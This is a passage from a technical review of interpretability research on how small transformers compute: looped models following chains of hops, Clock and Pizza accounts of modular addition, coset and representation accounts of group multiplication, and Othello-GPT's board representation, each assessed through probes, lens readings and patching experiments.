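Another control checked whether the probes benefited from leakage between training and test data. Five queries share each edge list, so splitting the queries at random can put the same cycle in both sets, and a probe could score well by remembering it. Sesodia and colleagues first split the queries at random and later split by whole prompts. They probed one looped run with both splits. The onsets were layers 8, 12, 16 and 16 with the random split and 8, 11, 15 and 16 with the split by prompt. The small differences arise because the random-split probes read only the end of each four-layer iteration. Leakage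 therefore did not cause the staircase in that run.

The cycle also has a shortcut. With 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as 4 hops backward, so no query needs more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues checked whether the model used this shortcut in one run of the 16-iteration model. On walks of 12 hops, all twelve forward nodes were readable, with peak selectivities of 0.92 to 0.96, while the three nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29. But this model has enough iterations to make 12 forward hops at one per iteration. The 4 × 8 model doesn't, so it would benefit more from going backwards, and the check didn't include it. A cycle of 32 nodes removes the shortcut for walks of up to 15 hops, but it was too hard for most of the models. One run of a looped transformer solved walks of up to six hops, and no run of an ordinary transformer got past the first hop.

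### When the lens misses the walk

Sesodia and colleagues applied the logit lens by stopping the loop after each iteration and running the model's output layer. In one 4 × 8 run, the lens showed the node of hop 4 after iteration 4, hop 5 after iteration 5, and so on, with probabilities rising from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. It assigned a probability of at most 0.10 to nodes that the walk had already passed, although probes could still read those nodes for about two more iterations.

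The lens followed the walk like this in only one run for each number of iterations. In the other runs it showed only the answer, and in models with four or eight iterations it did so reliably only after the last iteration. Probes could read the intermediate nodes in most of these runs, so the nodes must have been present in directions that the output layer does not use. A researcher using only the lens would have found no steps in most of the looped models. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why an earlier lens study found little sign of a step-by-step chain in Huginn, a pretrained looped model.

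The same gap appears when a model has to recall the links of the chain from its weights. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped transformers to answer questions that chain many stored facts. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined both those models and retrained versions of them. Probes could read the intermediate entities in the right order. But at the answer position, the output layer ranked the start entity or an intermediate one first in at most 6.7 percent of chains. The exception was the next-to-last entity, which ranked first more often in some runs.

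A clear lens reading can also mislead. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two loops on questions that join two facts, such as who the wife of Alice's son is. After the first loop, the lens gave the correct intermediate entity (the son) a probability of essentially 1. Yet the model answered only 71.1 percent of new questions correctly, and 8.3 percent when the entities had appeared in training only in single facts. The first loop had computed the entity, but in a form that the second loop often couldn't use. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the intermediate vector with the entity's input embedding, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on both sets.

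### Patching and the composed answer

To test whether the looped model uses the states that the probes read, Sesodia and colleagues took a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different start node. They copied the donor's states, at the position before the answer and at the first answer digit, into the model's computation on the original prompt and let the remaining iterations finish. On six-hop walks, two runs gave the donor's answer every time when the swap came after the second iteration, and a third did when it came after the sixth. A fourth run gave the donor's answer 97 percent of the time when the swap came after the second iteration. The fifth, which often answered wrongly even without a swap, gave it 46 to 70 percent of the time.

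The swapped states determine the answer, but they may not hold an intermediate node. Because the two prompts share a cycle, the output would be the same whether the states held the donor's start node, its current node or its finished answer. A donor with the same start node but a different cycle can distinguish these cases. Suppose the original cycle is A→B→C→D→E→F→A and the donor's is A→D→B→F→C→E→A. Both walks start at A and take four hops, and the swap comes after the second hop.

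| What the swapped state holds | Expected output |
|---|---|
| The start node, A | E, the original answer |
| The donor's current node, B | D, two hops from B on the original cycle |
| The donor's finished answer, C | C |

A step-by-step walk would produce D, the composed answer. Sesodia and colleagues found composed answers above chance in only one of five 4 × 8 runs, where they made up at most 19 percent of outputs. The 16-iteration model did not produce them above chance.

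This result weakens the simplest interpretation of the staircase, in which the model holds the current node and looks up its successor in the prompt. The state may also hold other information, such as edges copied from the donor's list or the next edge's position in that list, either of which would be wrong for the new prompt. The model could still be following the chain one hop at a time, but the same-cycle swap alone can't establish that.

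Some looped models do pass a test of this kind. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two existing looped designs on a task where each input token names a relation, such as "employer of", to apply to the current entity. In one design, they replaced the state at the answer position with the state from another example. The model then applied the original prompt's next relation to the other example's entity with high accuracy, even at hops beyond its training length.

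In a more selective swap, Massoli and colleagues replaced only the part of the state at a single position that their probe used to identify the entity, 199 dimensions out of 768. On chains of ten hops, swaps before the second to fifth loops produced the donor's answer in 79 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 21 percent for equally large changes in random directions. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases. In this model, the next steps use the information the probe detects, and the route to the entity hardly matters. But the donor and original shared all their remaining relations, so this test doesn't show that the entity would combine correctly with a different continuation.

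### What late readability can mean

The ordinary model may still compute the hops one at a time, even though the nodes become readable in a late burst. Four hops between layers 26 and 30 leave about one layer per hop, and in two of the three runs the nodes appeared in order. The model may spend 25 layers gathering the edges and then follow them quickly. In the remaining run, the third hop became readable one layer after the answer, which is odd for a serial walk. This could be a side effect of copying the last edge to get the answer, since that edge also contains the node before it.

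Ordinary models also show results late when the task takes only one step. Massoli and colleagues trained looped and ordinary transformers to recall facts about invented people, such as their birth city. They read each depth with a tuned lens, which they trained to predict the correct fact. The looped models reached half of their final readable information 23 to 65 percent of the way through, depending on the number of people and loops. Ordinary models of the same total depth and width reached that point at 81 to 88 percent, and narrower ones with about as many parameters as the looped models reached it at 93 to 99 percent. Recalling a birth city involves no chain of hops, so lateness alone is weak evidence of how a model composes hops.

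The timing also depends on the training signal. When Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to give the answer after every loop, with a separate output normalisation for each loop, almost all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tried. The extra losses in Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary model may have had a similar effect. They may have made existing intermediate results readable or taught the model a different algorithm, and the probe results are consistent with either.

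The position of the probe also affects which hops it can detect. Liang and colleagues found that one of their looped designs keeps the current entity at the answer position throughout, while the other passes it along the relation tokens, so that each entity becomes readable at the token that produced it. Both work step by step, but a probe at the answer position would miss most of the chain in the second design. Sesodia and colleagues probed only the position before the answer, so they may have missed hops that the ordinary model computed at an earlier token of the query, moving the results over near the end.

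If the ordinary model uses pointer doubling, each node's position in the edge list should hold the node two hops ahead, then the node four hops ahead. But a token can use only what comes before it, and in a shuffled list an edge's successor appears among the earlier edges only about half the time. Full doubling would therefore be difficult, although the model could prepare some of the jumps before it reads the query.

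Sanford and colleagues' task avoids this obstacle because every hop leads backwards in the text. They trained ordinary transformers with two to six layers, and each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow. They also compared attention patterns with the correct jumps. On one 16-hop input to a six-layer model, heads in layers 2 to 6 linked tokens to those 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, respectively. Averages over more inputs showed similar growth. This is much more direct evidence of a parallel algorithm than late readability, although attention patterns alone don't prove that the model uses every link.

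Sesodia and colleagues report lens and patching results only for looped models. The ordinary model's late burst could therefore come from a fast serial walk, a partly parallel computation, or a walk whose early stages a probe at that position can't detect. Patching the ordinary model at the query tokens before layer 25, and probing the edge list for two-hop and four-hop jumps, would help distinguish these explanations.

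### Measuring when each answer settles

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, used a measure that depends on how the computation grows with the input. Their looped transformers read a sequence of group elements, such as permutations, and output the running product at every position. For an input of length n, the convergence time τ(n, i) is the first loop after which the output at position i no longer changes:

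τ(n, i) = min{k : output at loop t = final output, for all t ≥ k}

Zhang and colleagues compute it only for inputs that the model solves, and then see how the largest τ grows with n.

| Algorithm | Growth of the largest τ | 32 elements | 64 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut | None | Same | Same |
| Scan in pairs, one round per loop | log₂(n) | 5 | 6 |
| Serial, one position per loop | n | 32 | 64 |

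They introduced it because common tests of looped models can miss the computation entirely. Once a looped model has finished computing, further loops leave its state almost unchanged. Skipping a late loop then does no harm, and successive loops look alike, whatever algorithm the model used. In a pilot study, 50 models solved enough examples to test. Skipping any single loop left all their correct answers correct, although the models varied widely in how well they handled longer inputs.

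Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on a model that had to work serially, because each token became visible only one loop after the previous one. τ grew by exactly one loop per token, which shows that the measure can detect serial computation. They don't report a similar check on a model known to run a scan, so they haven't shown that it can also detect logarithmic growth.

The models they trained without this restriction also worked from left to right. A boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved along the input at a steady speed v, and the training budget set that speed. If a model trained on inputs of length n with T loops, v was close to n/T, the slowest speed that would finish in time. The results for small models on S4, the permutations of four objects, were:

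| Loops in training | Positions per loop needed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, speed grew almost exactly in proportion to the speed the budget required, with an exponent of 0.98. On parity, however, models never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, and on A5 they reached only about 2.5 when the budget required 4. The process is serial only from loop to loop. A two-layer block that advances four positions at a time has to combine some elements in parallel or use products it prepared earlier, much as Sesodia and colleagues' four-iteration model made several hops in one iteration.

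Some of the best evidence for the serial process does not require access to the activations. Zhang and colleagues trained some S4 models with only about log₂(n) + 3 loops, which is eight for 32 elements and enough for a scan in pairs. But the small models advanced only about two positions per loop and got the later positions wrong. Their accuracy on 32 elements was 69 percent with 8 loops, 95 percent with 12 and 97 percent with 16. The extra loops corrected later positions, as expected from a moving boundary. Accuracy fell again with 24 or more loops.

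τ has a weakness in that, like the logit lens, it depends on what the model's own output layer shows after each loop. If a model computed its results one by one but converted them into output form only in the last loop, τ would be the same for every position and the computation would look like a shortcut. Most of Sesodia and colleagues' looped models with four or eight iterations behaved much like this under the logit lens.

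Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the boundary by patching. They replaced the state at one position and loop with the state from another input and let the model finish. Later positions that the boundary had already passed kept their answers, those it had not reached gave wrong answers, and the line between the two groups moved at the speed given by τ. Zhang and colleagues also stress that no damage spread to earlier positions, but this is much weaker evidence. Most of their models had no position encoding, so they could represent the order of the elements only if each position was blocked from attending to later ones, and that block alone stops damage from spreading backward.

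The same experiments showed that patching can miss a serial result. In most of the tested models, corrupting a finished running product permanently ruined the output at that position. In one A5 model, the damage was only 2 percent, because the model repaired the value in the following loops. A researcher who patched only finished products would conclude that this model didn't use them, although it had computed them in order.

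### Does sharing weights change the algorithm?

Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights across layers turns what would be a parallel scan into a serial process. There is good evidence for one part of this claim, that their looped models work serially. The boundary persisted even when the model had learned position encodings, which would have helped it find the right partners for a scan.

Support for the parallel half comes from other work, mainly *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. In their own comparison, Zhang and colleagues used networks with 12 layer computations and between 1 set of weights (fully shared) and 12 (fully untied). At equal parameter counts, the fully untied network did worst on long S4 inputs, with 15 percent accuracy against 21 percent for the fully shared one. On A5, every network with three or more sets of weights failed to learn the task. But when they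 kept the width constant, so that untied networks had more parameters, the fully untied network did slightly better than the fully shared one on both groups. They report only accuracy for these controls, and a network's failure at a task doesn't reveal which algorithm it would have used to solve it.

The scans that Li and colleagues found give the argument only limited support, because their models were too shallow to run the serial alternative. In pretrained looped models, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the shared block has nearly the same average effect at every iteration, as a repeated program would, but that a layer's contribution to the final output depends on when it runs, as in an ordinary deep network. A direct test would measure convergence times and patching effects in an ordinary and a looped model that both solve the same group task and have enough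 layers for either algorithm.

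## Modular arithmetic: several mechanisms that fit the same behaviour

Adding two numbers modulo a prime p means taking the remainder of their sum after division by p. This takes a single step, unlike the long sequences that looped transformers compose. Researchers have reverse-engineered small networks trained on this task down to individual neurons, but later work replaced some of their descriptions within three years. The competing accounts all describe a parallel computation, but they disagree about what its parts compute.

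### Adding with sines and cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and it answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delay is known as grokking.

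The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrix gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

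Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that each number is a turn of 51.4 degrees. The embedding of 3 is (−0.901, 0.434), and that of 5 is (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas in step 2 combine these into (0.623, 0.782), which is the point for the number 1. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

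One frequency is enough here, but modulo 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, and slight noise could put the wrong answer ahead. The network therefore uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others.

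This algorithm is parallel because the computation for each frequency doesn't depend on the result for any other, so adding frequencies makes the network wider but not deeper. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes even the individual neurons in a similar kind of network as voters. Each neuron's vote is biased by its own frequency and phase, but the biases cancel when the network adds up many different votes. The mechanism therefore resembles a bundle of heuristics, except that their sum is correct on every input.

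Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing or replacing parts of the network. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on a + b | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
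| Keep everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably. These results are strong evidence that the answer depends almost entirely on waves in a + b at the five frequencies. They are much weaker evidence of how the network produces those waves, because all these changes act on the neurons' outputs or on later stages. Most of the later disagreement is about how the network produces the waves.

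### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza. It compares two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gives both numbers the same constant weight. Both transformers place the numbers on circles and answer correctly.

The Clock needs to multiply the two embeddings, which ordinary attention can do. The Pizza only averages them, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

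(Eₐ + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, so the network must ignore its sign, and the MLP can do this with absolute values. The distance from the centre, however, depends on a − b. The two algorithms therefore score a candidate c differently:

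Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the example modulo 7, these four sums all have the answer 1:

| Sum | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The Pizza is least accurate when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, while the ordinary-attention network reached 100 percent.

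"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change to each embedding affects a logit. In the Pizza algorithm, the network adds the embeddings first, so the same change to either one has the same effect. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs.

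| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Once a circle was isolated, the Pizza formula also explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. As the strength of attention was gradually increased, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. But the two algorithms don't cover most of the networks trained, because only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only roughly a tenth of those with two to four layers did.

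Probes for the frequencies alone could not separate the Clock from the Pizza. Both networks place their inputs on circles, so a probe for cos(wa) would succeed on both. A probe for cos(w(a+b)) after the MLP would also do well on both, because the plain wave explains 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance of the Pizza's rescaled wave. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured this overlap on artificial examples and found 0.81 in both directions. A more informative measure was how much the Pizza terms add to a fit that already contains the Clock terms. They added 0.19 for an artificial Pizza, but at most 0.0012 for that study's trained networks.

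A linear probe between the attention and the MLP should distinguish the two mechanisms better. In the Clock account, cos(w(a+b)) is already present at that point. In the Pizza account, the model has only a sum of separate terms in a and b there, so no linear probe can recover cos(w(a+b)).

### A common account of modular addition

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined almost exactly this place in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and analysed the neurons' inputs. In the Pizza network, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected for midpoints. The supposed Clock network had the same disc, although the Clock account predicts a circle. Its neurons were also most active when a and b were close together,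 a pattern thought to be typical of the Pizza.

They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally, and that both networks run the same algorithm. The disc is good evidence against the original description of the Clock network, though a component with less than 1 percent of the variance could still affect the output. The claim that both networks run the same algorithm is less well supported, because they still differ greatly in gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Something in their computation must therefore differ, even if it isn't what Zhong and colleagues thought.

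*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader account. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron is active only if the answer is in its group, and combining groups from several frequencies leaves one candidate.

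They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the bound gives four frequencies, and it gives six for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

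McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They could describe the input to nearly every first-layer neuron as the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, and replacing the neurons with such waves generally left accuracy intact. Describing later transformer layers also required waves in a + b. Their account covers many architectures partly because it leaves out detail, treating Clock and Pizza as two possible implementations of one abstract algorithm. Seven months later, some of the same researchers argued that one of these two implementations doesn't occur.

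Multiplication modulo a prime shows how the choice of basis can hide a mechanism. Earlier researchers found waves of all frequencies in networks trained on it, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to their use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. The transform suited to multiplication showed only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. A researcher who probed only for the additive frequencies could easily have mistaken this compact algorithm for a large collection of rules.

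### Matrices or cosets in group multiplication

Researchers disagreed even more directly about networks that compose two permutations of five objects, the group S5. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that these networks use representation theory. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the input permutations a and b, then multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

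The evidence looked strong. Two representations, one of which is parity, explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the ρ(ab) part of the larger representation from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts made no difference. Replacing neurons with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70 percent.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found a different mechanism. A coset here is a set of permutations that share some property, such as sending object 1 to place 5. In their account, a typical neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from each of the two permutations, depending on the coset each belongs to. The two numbers sum to zero if and only if the product sends 1 to 5, so when the neuron is active, the product does not send 1 to 5. The ReLU function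 sets negative sums to zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed are needed to detect those cases. Together, the 25 combinations of object and place identify the permutation.

Of 128 networks trained on S5, 126 kept their accuracy when Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that didn't follow cosets. Based on the cancellation, the researchers also predicted that reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution would ruin the answers, and that reversing both would do no harm. Accuracy was 0 percent with one sign reversed and 100 percent with both reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that ReLU discards, reduced the loss.

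They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for parity, where the matrices are single numbers. They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. Counting the cosets that ab and c share gives scores that correlate with the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), so both mechanisms predict similar logits.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both research teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors. For S5's main representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. A neuron built this way follows both a single representation and a coset.

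This account also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest vector set for the rarer one has ten members, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, faster than trying every input. On 100 networks trained on S5, their own account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks, and the average guarantee was 50.4 percent. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy for any of them. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one doesn't refute it, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the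 networks.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have used the coset mechanism as described, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it less strongly than they had seemed to.

Later papers use different vocabularies. Marchetti and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and find an essentially equivalent structure in their own construction. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training leaves each neuron with a single frequency, which fits the vocabulary of representations. McCracken and colleagues instead conjecture that networks trained on any group will contain exact or approximate cosets.

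A benchmark that used these mechanisms as ground truth would have needed several corrections. With the 2023 labels, it would have marked a method wrong for correctly finding the disc in the Clock network or cosets in S5 networks. The measurements have held up better than the labels, so it would be safer to score a method on predicting the effect of an intervention than on naming the algorithm. The serial–parallel distinction has survived every revision, since matrices, cosets and vector sets all describe many neurons working in parallel in one hidden layer.

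### Can there be a single correct explanation?

Closer study might settle these disputes, but only if the usual tests allow just one answer. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this on networks so small that they could list and test all the competing explanations. They found that neither of the usual methods gives a unique result. If researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it, several circuits can reproduce the behaviour, and one circuit can have several interpretations. If researchers start with an algorithm and look for the part of the network that matches it under causal interventions, several algorithms can match the network, and one algorithm can match it in several places.

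For example, suppose a network has two binary inputs, A and B, and a hidden unit that is active when at least one of them is 1. The unit could represent the logical statement "A or B" or the count "the total is at least 1". These interpretations agree on all four possible inputs, so no swap between those inputs can distinguish them. If a second unit is active on the same inputs, either unit could belong to the circuit.

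The same problem occurs to varying degrees in pretrained language models, even though larger models, with many more inputs, might be expected to leave less room for alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tried every subset of the small neuron groups that seemed responsible for an answer, in models from three families. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

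Some of the alternatives may just be different descriptions of the same mechanism. This is plausible for matrices and cosets, which Wu and colleagues could largely combine. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Faithfulness scores may not show which circuit is better, since they sometimes misrank circuits even when researchers have planted the right one.

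An interchange intervention needs a map that identifies which part of the activations holds a given variable. Researchers usually use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm, and the test becomes meaningless.

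Suppose a researcher looks for a running parity in the compiled parity program that counts, at a layer that still holds the whole input. A sufficiently powerful map could decode the input, calculate the running parity itself, and, after a swap, write back whatever activations make the rest of the network give the expected answer. The test would then indicate that the network computes a serial chain, when the network only counts and the map computes the chain.

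Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but the restriction needs a justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats it as part of the wider question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that the network implements an algorithm. The paper notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly nonlinear form, but that nobody had found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That supports linear maps as a starting point for language models, though researchers who search mainly with linear tools are also less likely to find exceptions. A linear map fails on the counting program, for example, because it can't read the parity from the stored count.

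## Othello: a readable board state computed by many local rules

A game of Othello is a chain of up to 60 dependent steps, whereas adding two numbers modulo a prime takes one. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of Othello moves. A short program can calculate the correct board after every move, so the researchers know the rules and every intermediate state, but not how the network computes the board.

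### The game and the model

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Which discs a move traps depends on earlier flips, as in this row of five squares:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
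|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | White | Black | White | – | – |
| Black plays 4 | White | Black | **Black** | Black | – |
| White plays 5 | White | **White** | **White** | **White** | White |

If the third disc had stayed white, White's move would have flipped only the fourth, and the second would still be black. The second square's final colour therefore depends on an earlier flip at another square.

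Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its task is to predict the next move from only a list of squares, such as D3, E3. It is not given the rules, the colours or the board. Because any legal move counts as correct, it does not need the look-ahead that researchers study in chess networks.

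The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check for memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another model without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all those possible. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

### Reading the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 percent, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 percent. The researchers concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form.

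Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a different choice of labels made a linear probe work. They labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. These were the best accuracies at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
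| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is. The conversion is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute from two separately stored features. The first linear probes failed because their labels were colors, much as additive frequencies hid the compact algorithm for modular multiplication.

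Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the list of moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a classifier could predict the board from who placed each disc, without simulating any flips. With the labels black, white and empty, it reached 80 percent, which is higher than the linear probe's accuracy. With the labels mine, yours and empty, it reached 81 percent, while the linear probe on the model reached 99 percent. Garg calculates that this probe recovers 92 percent of the possible improvement over the classifier. The model must therefore represent the effects of flips, whatever method it uses to compute them.

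A newer probe, from Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), treats squares and colours as separate concepts that the model combines. It gives a more compact description of how the model stores the board but does not address how the model computes it.

### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the colour of one square in its activations. They adjusted the activations at the last move, from layer 4 onwards, until the probe's output matched the new colour. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on positions that can arise in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on positions that no legal game can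 reach.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These results suggested that Othello-GPT has a world model, an internal representation of the process that generates its data. The main alternative was that it relied on surface statistics, a long list of correlations between moves. The impossible boards are particularly strong evidence against this, because no correlation in the training data could have covered them directly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argues that a world model implies a modular network, in which many early circuits together compute one board and many later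 circuits use it.

The edits are good evidence that the later circuits use the stored board, but they are no evidence that the early circuits compute it move by move. An edit replaces the computed board, and the later layers could respond in the same way whether the original was computed by a serial update, a scan or thousands of separate rules. A probe can likewise be right about what the model represents without showing whether the model computed it serially.

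Another probe result is easy to overinterpret. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 97 percent. Removing this signal for a flipped square often made the model predict moves as if the flip had not happened. A serial algorithm would need this information to update the previous board, but the researchers point out that applying such updates recursively would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

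### One rule and its neuron

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined how Othello-GPT computes the board. Empty squares are easy to find because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes how attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares earlier moves have filled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had found that a probe for empty squares was 76.8 percent accurate before the first attention sublayer and 98.9 percent accurate after it. The model therefore computes this part of the board in roughly one step, handling many squares in parallel.

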